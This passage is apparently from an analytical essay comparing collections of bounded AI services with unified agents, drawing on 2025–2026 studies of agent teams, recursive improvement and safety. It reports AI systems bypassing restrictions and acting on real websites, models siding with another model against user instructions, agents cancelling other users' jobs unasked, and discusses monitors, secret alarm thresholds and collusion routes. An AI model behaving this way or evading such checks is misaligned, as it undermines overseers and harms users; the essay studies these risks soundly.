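Narayanan and Kapoor think human power comes from reliance on tools. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their technology lets them do vastly more. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than those people. They also expect human work to shift to tasks machines cannot yet do, because automated work becomes cheap.

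They still expect serious harm, including greater inequality, concentrated power and weaker democracy, although they think it unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, which brought exploitation and harsh working conditions, and then socialism in response. But industrial workers had influence partly because factories needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove the need for workers. People may keep similar influence if they continue to direct and supervise AI systems, but the precedent is much less reassuring if AI does that work too.

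Rival services may also be less independent than they seem, because they can run on the same few models and data centres. Suppose the two benefits services use the same underlying model and each makes 300 mistakes, 200 of them shared. They would then disagree on only 200 claims, and caseworkers who checked those claims would find 100 of the first service's mistakes and miss the other 200. Changing suppliers would leave those 200 mistakes in place.

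Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about security, comparing reliance on one model to the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which helped computer worms spread in the 2000s. They also grant that a very large company's failure could be catastrophic. They propose resilience, which means preparing to limit damage when something goes wrong, and they favour competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one. With an open model, a hospital could leave its supplier, though it would still need computers to run the model.

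Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend measures that keep power spread among many people, and want governments to be ready to change course. They admit that some of these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one appeared. The measures might therefore make lock-in by a single agent more likely.

### What could prove the view wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters most for reversibility, because supervisors would lose much of their control over a service that could persuade them not to replace it. Narayanan and Kapoor also considered the speed of adoption worth watching, and in 2025 they knew of no case of rapid AI adoption for consequential tasks. Their view would lose much of its support if hospitals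 and courts began handing important decisions to AI faster than regulators could respond.

Recursive improvement is a harder test, and Narayanan and Kapoor's position on it has shifted. In the 2025 guide, they argued that the main limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so better technical design could not remove them. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI began improving itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) made a similar condition central to his argument, writing that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive improvement makes the future unlike the past. In a separate note, he wrote that full recursive improvement, with no people in the process, is where the balance between human and AI control could break. He would rather regulate that process than limit computing power.

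In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the company's benchmark scores had improved over one year at twice the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) takes this as a sign that a crude form of recursive improvement has already begun.

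A doubled pace at one company means that institutions may have to adapt to much more capable systems than they would have faced at the old pace. But it does not refute Hanson, since rivals may be speeding up as well, or Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard benchmarks as a measure of methods rather than practical use.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive improvement. They had already asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. If reviewers began to accept the papers, people would have less reason to stay involved in AI research, and Narayanan's bottleneck would be weaker there.

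Organisations that try to stop using a service would provide more direct evidence. If the view is right, most of them should succeed at a cost they can bear. Repeated failures, even where rival suppliers were available, would be strong evidence against it.

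## Whether combinations of specialised systems match general ones

In 2019 nobody could test whether a combination of services could match a unified agent, because AI systems were too weak to attempt most of the work in either form. Researchers have since run many experiments comparing one AI agent with a team of agents on the same tasks. The agents are nearly always general-purpose models, so the results are better evidence about dividing work than about narrow systems.

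### General models in many roles

A test from November 2026 gives a good idea of how developers now combine AI systems. In *RoboTeam* (Fan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), models controlled between 4 and 16 simulated robot arms, which had to cooperate on jobs such as passing timbers along a line or building a picture from coloured cubes. The models saw the scene only through cameras, and the simulation kept running while they reasoned. In the most flexible arrangement, one agent starts with control of all the arms. When it finds work to share, it copies itself and gives the copy control of some arms, which the copy returns when its job is done. Each copy has the original's full history, so it needs no briefing.

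The two best models worked in different ways. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol divided its work among copies and finished 28 of the 36 tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 worked mostly as one agent and finished 27. Sol's copies are identical and any of them could do any of the jobs, whereas Drexler expected in 2019 that developers would train separate systems for separate jobs. But Sol does become several agents for a while, each with a bounded job, so it isn't a lone agent either.

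The use of an orchestrator to delegate bounded jobs supports Drexler's view of how the work would be organised, while the reliance on a single general model for all the abilities supports Ngo's view of the technology. The evidence doesn't settle their disagreement about goals. Although the robot agents stopped when they had built their picture, a developer could give the same arrangement a task with no end.

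In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) favour combining many systems over relying on one. They argue that intelligence has always grown through social organisation, and that AI will do so too. Their most interesting evidence comes from single models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In an earlier study, the researchers found that this reasoning often resembles a debate between several points of view. By strengthening the debate, they showed that it helps to explain the models' accuracy on hard problems.

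This evidence supports Ngo at least as well as Drexler. Each model gained from several viewpoints within a single system. The debate among those viewpoints emerged when developers rewarded the models only for correct answers, without anyone designing it. Ngo similarly expected training to find better internal structures than people could specify.

### One agent against several

In the broadest comparison so far, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. The researchers, most of them at Google, gave one agent and each team the same instructions, tools and total computing budget. They tried four kinds of team:

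- Independent agents work without any contact, and a final step joins their results.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also exchange messages directly.

The table gives a single agent's average score and how much the best and worst kinds of team changed it. The changes are relative, so the best team in financial analysis raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%.

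| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, the change was −0.3%. This average combines two very different situations. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news about a merger while another read company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. An agent working alone covered these in turn, none of them in much depth.

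By contrast, a single agent making a diorite wall in Minecraft looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and told another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary. Because the computing budget was fixed, every message between agents also left less for planning.

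Even where teams did well, they used more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each success than a single agent did. Centralised teams used about three times as many, and hybrid teams five times as many.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to improve results where a single agent solved less than about 45% of the tasks, and to worsen them where it solved more. This rule correctly predicted whether a team would help or hurt in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. The statistical support for the rule weakened once the researchers accounted for correlations between results on the same task set. If the rule is roughly right, it is consistent with Rohin Shah's expectation that single systems would gradually take over work from structured ones.

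The rule did not hold in customer service. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) ran about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and an adviser on company policy. In 13 valid comparisons with a single agent, the team did worse 12 times and tied once, scoring 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two cases where the single agent scored clearly below 45% and the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

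Yang and Shi limited the team's output to several times what one agent usually needed. They also tested the three weakest cases without the limit, and there the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

Part of the failure came from how Yang and Shi built the team. They did not give the orchestrator descriptions of the database agent's tools, so it sometimes ordered actions that did not exist. The database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. When Yang and Shi later provided the descriptions in a small trial, the share rose to 13 of 18, but they did not repeat the main experiment. The models were also small or mid-sized. The result is therefore strong evidence against this particular team but weaker evidence against teams in general. It does support Ngo's point that an orchestrator needs to understand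 a good deal about the work it hands out.

On web research, the Google study also tested centralised teams that combined a strong and a weak model from the same company. For all three companies, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. An orchestrator has to know what its workers can do, but it may not have to be the most capable system in the team.

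### When speed matters

These comparisons fixed the computing budget and measured how much work succeeded. Teams look much better when judged by how long the work takes, which may matter more to a customer.

In the robot test, one agent, a team with an orchestrator, a team without one and the self-copying arrangement each finished 27 to 29 of the 36 tasks. On the tasks they had in common, the three arrangements with several agents were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast as the single agent. With the largest numbers of arms, a typical task took the single agent 22 hours and the team with an orchestrator 5.5 hours. The two fixed teams used 1.7 to 1.9 times as many tokens as the self-copying arrangement. Fan and colleagues ran each arrangement once per task, so the small differences in tasks finished mean little, but the difference in speed is too large to be chance.

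Adding agents helps only up to a point. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in tests on building web applications, the tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose.

Dividing a task among several agents helps when its parts can be done at the same time and need little from one another, as with reading different documents or moving different objects. Division makes performance worse when each step depends on the last, or when all the agents would need the same changing information. A hospital could split a review of 500 papers on a cancer drug among many agents. A single agent would be a better choice for timing one patient's doses, because each dose depends on how the patient responded to the previous one.

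### Two proofs that point in opposite directions

Ngo doubted that one service could pass its understanding on to another, and Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turn a similar thought into mathematics. Let *C* be everything an agent has read and worked out, *M* a message it writes to a colleague, and *Y* the correct answer. The agent makes the message from *C*, so the message cannot contain more information about the answer than *C* does:

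I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent with all of *C* could always write the same message to itself and answer from that. The best single agent therefore never does worse than the best team. Gwern's proof that agents beat tools works in the same way, because there too the winner can imitate the loser.

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of agent team on questions that require several facts in a row, giving each the same number of tokens for thinking. The single agent was best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. The margins were small. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% correct, against 38.0% for a team that debated and 37.6% for one that worked in sequence.

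The proof assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of the information it has. Real models overlook information in long or cluttered texts, where a team that filters the material well can do better. The proof also covers only reasoning about information that one agent already holds, not cases where each agent collects different information, as in the financial tasks.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* that a set of specialists will outperform any single model if a router sends each task to the right specialist.

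Part of Liao and colleagues' argument is that a single general model has to compromise between tasks, which they call the "Average Trap". Suppose a model has one adjustable number, *θ*, and its error is *θ*² on translation and (*θ* − 2)² on chemistry. A translation specialist would have *θ* = 0 and a chemistry specialist *θ* = 2, and neither would make any error. A single model that does each job half the time has its lowest average error at *θ* = 1, where its error is 1 on each.

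Training a very small model on two different tasks can force a compromise between them. A large network can distinguish inputs that are sentences from inputs that are molecules and process each differently, so a single setting of its billions of parameters may suit both tasks without compromise.

The larger part of the argument concerns how much data learning takes. Suppose it takes *D* numbers to describe any possible input, and the single model assumes only that similar inputs have similar answers. With *N* examples, its error shrinks roughly as *N*^(−1/*D*). Each specialist's own task is simpler and takes only *d* numbers to describe. With *K* specialists and a perfect router, the error shrinks roughly as *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*). In an invented case with *D* = 12, *d* = 3 and ten specialists, and leaving out constant factors, the errors would be:

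| Examples | Single model | Ten specialists |
|---|---|---|
| One million | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| One trillion | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The paper accounts for the mistakes that real routers make. If the router is itself a neural network, the upper bound on its error rate grows with the square root of the number of specialists, so going from 10 to 1,000 specialists makes the bound ten times as large unless the router gets more training. Liao and colleagues conclude that there is a best number of specialists, beyond which routing mistakes outweigh the gains. In their formula, though, the specialists' own error also rises with *K* if *d* stays the same, so adding specialists helps only if each new division makes the tasks simpler.

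The specialists' advantage in the table comes almost entirely from assuming that the single model has to learn as if its inputs could be anything, while somebody has already sorted the specialists' inputs for them. If the single model discovered the groups itself, its error could fall at the faster rate too. The analysis of routing mistakes also assumes that what one specialist learns is almost useless for another's task. Drexler believes something close to this, but Shah doubts it.

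Liao and colleagues cite mixture-of-experts models, the design behind Google's 2017 translation network, as support for combining specialised systems. These models show that routing to specialists can improve performance, but a company can get this advantage inside one model, without dividing its product into services.

### AI research as two services

Drexler expected AI research to divide into services, and one recent experiment divides it this way. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) was designed to measure how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. A model called the Researcher describes each experiment in words, and a second model, the Coder, writes the program, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher never sees the code and cannot run any. Two monitoring systems read the messages between the two models, one in each direction.

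The eight tasks included choosing training data and training language models, and each attempt could use one specialised chip for up to 40 hours. The two researchers recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best expert on each task to reach the same result. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts.

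Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether the division itself did any harm. They had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, do the whole job alone, then compared the results with those it got as Researcher with a second copy as Coder. They scored both setups by how efficiently they used computing power, with the best human attempt set at 1.

| | Researcher and Coder | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (best expert = 1) | 0.84 | 0.80 |
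| Average cost of an attempt | $190 | $101 |

The difference in efficiency could easily be due to chance, and the divided version could be anywhere from about 30% less efficient to 67% more efficient. The difference in cost is clearer. Dividing the work nearly doubled the bill, which includes the cost of the monitors, but it also gave people a written record of every request and a point at which they could stop a bad one.

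This is the best evidence so far that AI research can be split between two services connected by a narrow channel without becoming much worse. It covers only part of research, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and supplied a clear score for each. When they withheld the score on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. They also had an AI system classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. Choosing a problem worth solving, or noticing that a strange result matters, may be harder to pass on in a written request.

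### Very large groups of agents

These teams were all small, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report for Google DeepMind, considers much larger ones. It describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which it defines as a system more capable than large organisations of people. One route is a collective of many human-level agents that could together achieve what none could alone, as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could. Developers might design such a collective, or it might emerge from a market in AI services, a possibility for which the report cites Drexler.

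According to Genewein and colleagues, human groups outperform individuals mainly because many people can work at once and because specialists can do things that generalists cannot. They think AI collectives now benefit mostly from having many agents work at once. Specialisation among today's agents is "often superficial", because it usually consists of giving different instructions to the same general model. They consider it an open question whether a group of near-identical models can gain from diversity as people do.

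The Google study provides a little evidence on this from 13 mixed teams doing web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Decentralised ones scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. But the models differed mainly in capability, so the experiment did not test specialists with different training.

Genewein and colleagues also point out that AI collectives could be far more centralised than human ones. A human chief executive needs layers of managers because no one can talk to 100,000 employees. An AI chief executive could talk to all of its employees, and they might all be copies of it. Such a group would resemble Drexler's collection of services, with thousands of agents doing bounded jobs, but it might act much more like a single agent, so the number of agents is a poor guide to which side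 was right.

### When a cheaper model is enough

Cost gives companies a reason to use several models even if one is the best at everything. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on AI tests has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. Near the middle of that range, work that needed the best model a year ago now costs about a tenth as much.

Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 tasks a day and that the best model costs $1 per task. Of these tasks, 800 are easy enough for a cheaper model, and only the best model can do the other 200. A router costs 2 cents per task and finds all the easy ones, but mistakes ten hard tasks for easy ones. The cheaper model then gets 810 tasks and fails at ten of them. If it costs *c* dollars per task, the hospital saves

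810 × (1 − *c*) − 20 dollars a day,

compared with the $1,000 it would pay to use the best model for everything. Dividing the saving by ten gives the amount of harm per failure at which the hospital would do better without the router.

| Cheaper model, per task | Daily cost with router | Saving | Harm per failure that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $291 | $709 | $70.90 |
| $0.50 | $615 | $385 | $38.50 |
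| $0.90 | $939 | $61 | $6.10 |

A badly worded meeting summary does much less than $70 of harm, so the hospital should send summaries to the cheap model. An overlooked drug reaction could do thousands of times more harm, so the hospital should pay for the best model for that work. If someone checks the results and notices the ten failures, the best model can redo them for about $10, which makes the router worthwhile in all three rows.

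A model's low price per token does not make up for its many failures on work that is too hard for it. In the robot test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used 25 billion tokens and finished one task, while GPT-6.1 Sol used 27 billion and finished 28.

Routing gives Drexler's services model an economic basis even if specialists are no better at any task. But the resulting collection differs from the one he described in 2019. The hospital's two models, for example, differ in price and general ability, but neither has a specialised skill that the other lacks.

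### What "narrow" now means

A narrow system in 2019, such as a translation program, could do only one thing, whatever its instructions. The narrow systems of 2026 are mostly general models in narrow roles. In *TasteVal*, Opus 4.8 could write its own programs, and did so when it worked alone. It did not do so as the Researcher because Jaffe and Sherburn blocked the commands it would have needed, and they checked its records afterwards to make sure it had not found a way round the block.

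None of these experiments tested Drexler's original design, a large collection of systems each trained for a separate job. The experiments show that general models in narrow roles can match a single general agent on some demanding work, including parts of AI research, and can beat it when the work can be split into parts done in parallel. These models fall well behind when the work can't be split, or when their roles are so narrow that the orchestrator lacks information about what the other models can do.

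A role is also much easier to change than a skill. The Researcher needs only a few new permissions to become an agent that does everything, whereas turning a translation program into a researcher would have meant building a new system. In Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison, expanding the Researcher's role this way would have cut the bill almost in half.

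## Whether a collection of bounded systems is safer than one agent

A collection of AI services could act together against the people who use it, as Bostrom feared a single powerful agent might. It could also do more ordinary harm if its members interfere with one another or none of them notices a mistake. Drexler's safety arguments are mostly about takeover, while most of the experiments are about ordinary harm. A collection of services might be much less likely than a unified agent to seize power but still make more mistakes.

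### Why a group of agents need not act as one

Drexler noticed that people discussing AI safety often treated a system of very intelligent agents as if it were a single agent. He began his reply with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. According to the theorem, if an agent's choices between risky options meet a few consistency conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

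These conditions are easy to meet. A system that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it never makes a second choice that could contradict the first. A service can therefore be rational in this sense without a plan for the world. There is also no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents, so a system of rational agents need not maximise anything.

Suppose a hospital uses two services to choose a patient's treatment, and changes the treatment only if both rank the new one higher. The options are a high dose, the same high dose from a more expensive supplier, and a low dose.

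| Service | Likes best | Likes second | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour control | High dose | Expensive high dose | Low dose |
| Side effects | Low dose | High dose | Expensive high dose |

The two services agree to replace the expensive high dose with the ordinary one. They never agree to move from either high dose to the low dose, or back again, because one of them always objects. If the pair were maximising a single utility *u*, its refusal to move in either direction would mean that

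*u*(high) = *u*(low) and *u*(expensive high) = *u*(low),

so the two high doses would have equal utility. But the pair does switch from the expensive one to the ordinary one, which requires *u*(high) > *u*(expensive high). No utility function over the three treatments fits the pair, although each service is perfectly consistent.

The result depends on the veto. If an orchestrator had each service score the treatments and chose the highest total, the pair would maximise that total. The hospital might well prefer this, since the veto leaves patients on whichever dose they started with. So Drexler is right that a collection of services need not behave like one agent, but people can easily combine services so that it does.

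He adds that rational agents acting separately can reach an outcome that all of them like less than another possible outcome. A client benefits when services compete or criticise one another's proposals, so he doesn't regard conflict between services as a fault. Conflict is less welcome when the agents work for different people who share a scarce resource.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this situation in 77 scenarios with up to five models. In each scenario, either one agent served all the users, or each user had a separate agent that could message the others. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

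| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of changes finished in time, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

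In the fourth setting, assistants placed a group order or booking for which one user had made a particular request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it by the time it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. Many agents placed the order before reading their messages.

The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever took any action also fell, from 66% to 10%, when the number of users sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and on the Chinese model Qwen cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Opus 5 never did this. Group scores were usually higher in runs with such interference, so anyone who looked only at those scores would miss it.

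Most of these problems had remedies. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team to 95.3%, above the single agent. In the group orders, a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the runs that had failed, compared with 46% for trying again. But each remedy was specific to its setting, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that nobody may be able to impose one where different people's agents interact.

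The single agent in these tests only had to share out one budget or calendar, so it was not a unified agent with open-ended goals. The results are a good reason to put one service in charge of a shared resource, which Drexler's model allows, but they don't support building anything broader.

### Goals that end with the task

Bostrom argued that agents with many different goals would all seek resources and try to keep themselves running. Drexler answers with Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If so, a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence, and it would gain nothing from resources that became useful next year.

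For this to work, the task has to be limited in time and resources as well as in subject. Around 1990 Marvin Minsky remarked to Drexler that even the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

Suppose a research system completes one unit of work a day, and could double its speed by first spending ten days acquiring more computers. Over *T* days it would complete *T* units by working normally, or 2(*T* − 10) units if it acquired the computers first. Acquiring them increases its output only if *T* is more than 20. This would not help a system with a one-day job, but it would help one running a two-year cancer programme. If a more capable system could acquire the computers in an hour, doing so would increase its output on any job longer than two hours. A time limit that is safe for today's services may therefore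 be too long for later ones.

Drexler accepts that an economy of AI services would still tend to accumulate resources and improve its technology, much as the present economy does. He calls these tendencies tropisms and denies that they amount to a will, because no single system plans them. This is a fair answer to the fear of a scheming AI, but it doesn't address Critch's production web, which would cause harm without any plan.

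Recent incidents show another gap in the argument. A system with a bounded goal may still use means that nobody allowed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or took actions on real websites that it should not have taken. The company considered the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

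Anthropic regarded these cases as much less severe than some cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier in the year. In those incidents, according to Anthropic, the models did harm but kept trying to solve the exercise throughout, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done.

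The earlier incidents partly support Drexler, since the models showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake. But the systems caused harm while doing their assigned jobs. Drexler suggests that developers penalise a system during training for its side effects and resource use, so that better training would also reduce side effects. Developers can penalise only the effects they can recognise and measure. For the rest, they need barriers outside the system, such as blocking web access.

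### Checks by other systems

People who cannot trust one very capable system might ask others to check its answers. A common objection is that the systems would collude. Drexler thinks collusion would be fragile, because it becomes harder as the number of systems grows and as they differ more in knowledge and purpose. If some systems are assigned to criticise the others, a single honest critic could expose a deception. Developers would tell each system only what its task required. Each would also be a fixed version with no memory of earlier problems, so it couldn't reward another system for past help.

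The number of critics matters less than how different they are. Suppose each of five critics has a 50% chance of accepting a deceptive answer. If they decide independently, the chance that all five accept it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they are identical copies that always make the same decision, the chance is still 50%. Most agent teams in 2026 consist of copies of one model, so they lack the diversity that Drexler's argument depends on.

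Small differences in instructions can keep copies of some models from all acting alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared a limited resource. With the model Sol, a group completed 5.12 jobs on average when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. The model Haiku made the same choice in every condition. These agents had no reason to deceive anyone, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about collusion.

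There is also some evidence that AI systems can side with one another. Anthropic has published case studies in which models acted on motives of their own against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) notes that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high together by watching the market, without exchanging messages. Drexler's conditions would prevent this, because his critics act once and cannot see what the others do. However, those conditions don't hold for a service that sets prices, buys supplies or trades shares, because it has to act repeatedly and its rivals can see what it does.

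Checks can also fail without any collusion, because each system leaves the problem to another. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis. Even a program that caught 27 of them without a single false alarm would cost

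(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money. In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager divided it among eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A company therefore can't assume that a team that behaves well on one task will behave well on another.

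Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, as when each bystander at an accident expects another to help. The programmers kept to their own parts. Teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they saw that patients would come to harm. Differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting a repair statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On the news task, the connection was much weaker and was consistent for only one model.

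Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions told them to consider the safety of the whole program. This casts some doubt on Drexler's plan to rely on critics, although he wanted critics that differed from the systems they checked, and these reviewers were copies of the agents they checked. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with authority to change any part of the program. The team became safer because that programmer had a much broader job than the others, who kept to narrow tasks.

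The study measures safety against what a single agent would choose. The teams that caught fewer cases also spent less money, so someone who cared more about the budget might have preferred their programs. But a hospital that tested one agent and then installed a team of copies would get a much less cautious system than it expected.

### Limiting what a system knows

Developers can restrict a service without understanding how it works. Drexler lists several ways to do this: choosing what information the system receives, limiting its size, training it on narrow tasks, and restarting it from a saved version so it keeps nothing from the last job. Developers can also test each component separately before connecting it to others. A system cannot use information it has never received and cannot infer, or pass that information to other systems. As Drexler puts it, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article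 from a knowledge of physics that included no language.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried something like this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, released in October 2026. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the environments where the model practised tasks, while trying to preserve its general programming skill, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks, The Decoder reports.

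Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. The most likely explanation is that breaking into software mainly takes ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Outside developers can also train an open model further and may be able to restore some of what Moonshot left out.

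Drexler's method should work better when the dangerous ability has little to do with the job. A translation service doesn't need to find flaws in software, so its developer could leave that ability out with little loss. A general-purpose model used for translation would usually still have it.

### Risks that Drexler accepted

Drexler never claimed that services would be inherently safe. He saw no sharp line between services and agents, and thought that connected services could come to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Evolution, after all, produced powerful agents from much simpler creatures. He expected harmful interactions between services to be common enough to give researchers plenty of experience with them before systems became extremely capable. The experiments on agent teams are modest evidence that researchers can gain such experience, since they revealed serious failures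 in simulated clinics and offices without harming real patients. They would give less warning if dangerous behaviour appeared only in much larger or more capable collections.

Misuse is a separate problem, because a service that stays within its task and obeys its user is just as useful to a criminal. Drexler expected AI to also help with detection and defence, but did not say whether criminals or defenders would gain more. Moonshot's experience suggests that developers will struggle to withhold the dangerous abilities while selling the useful ones.

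Drexler also warned about services that please the people they harm, such as games that AI makes more addictive and messages designed to appeal to people whether or not they are true. A critic that checks whether users got what they asked for would find nothing wrong. Someone has to decide when a service that people enjoy is bad for them, and he thought this might be impossible to settle because it involves both values and policy.

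### General ability that nobody set out to build

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind take up Drexler's idea that general intelligence could come from many limited systems, and they call the result a "patchwork AGI". A group of agents with different skills and tools can do a job that none could do alone. If enough such groups formed, the network might eventually do everything that people routinely do.

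Drexler saw this as something developers could do deliberately. The DeepMind researchers worry that it might happen without anyone planning or noticing it, since safety tests usually examine one model at a time. It could even happen suddenly if somebody introduced an orchestrator much better at finding the right agent for each task. The researchers suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems that no member could solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working closely together.

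They propose to have the agents trade with one another inside a controlled market, with four layers of protection:

- The rules of the market would separate it from the open internet, link each agent to a legal owner, charge agents for burdens they impose on others, and halt trading when activity looked dangerous.
- Each agent would have to meet minimum standards before it could enter, including resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to shut it down.
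- Human overseers and automated monitors would watch the whole network. They would keep some of their alarm thresholds secret, so that agents could not learn to stay just below them.
- Outside the market, governments and insurers would assign liability, set premiums according to risk, and prevent any group of agents from gathering too much computing power.

An agent might also have to deposit a bond before a high-stakes task, and lose it if an overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or carelessly. Suppose a dangerous shortcut would earn the agent's owner $100 and overseers catch one shortcut in five. The expected loss would then exceed the gain only if the bond were more than $500. If overseers caught only one in fifty, the bond would have to be more than $5,000. A bond is no substitute for good monitoring, and it would not deter an owner who cared about something other than money.

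Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single agent, because people can regulate what passes between agents even if they do not understand how any of them works internally. This is an advantage over one opaque system, as long as the important decisions show up in those exchanges. The approach is still mostly a proposal, because many of its measures need development.

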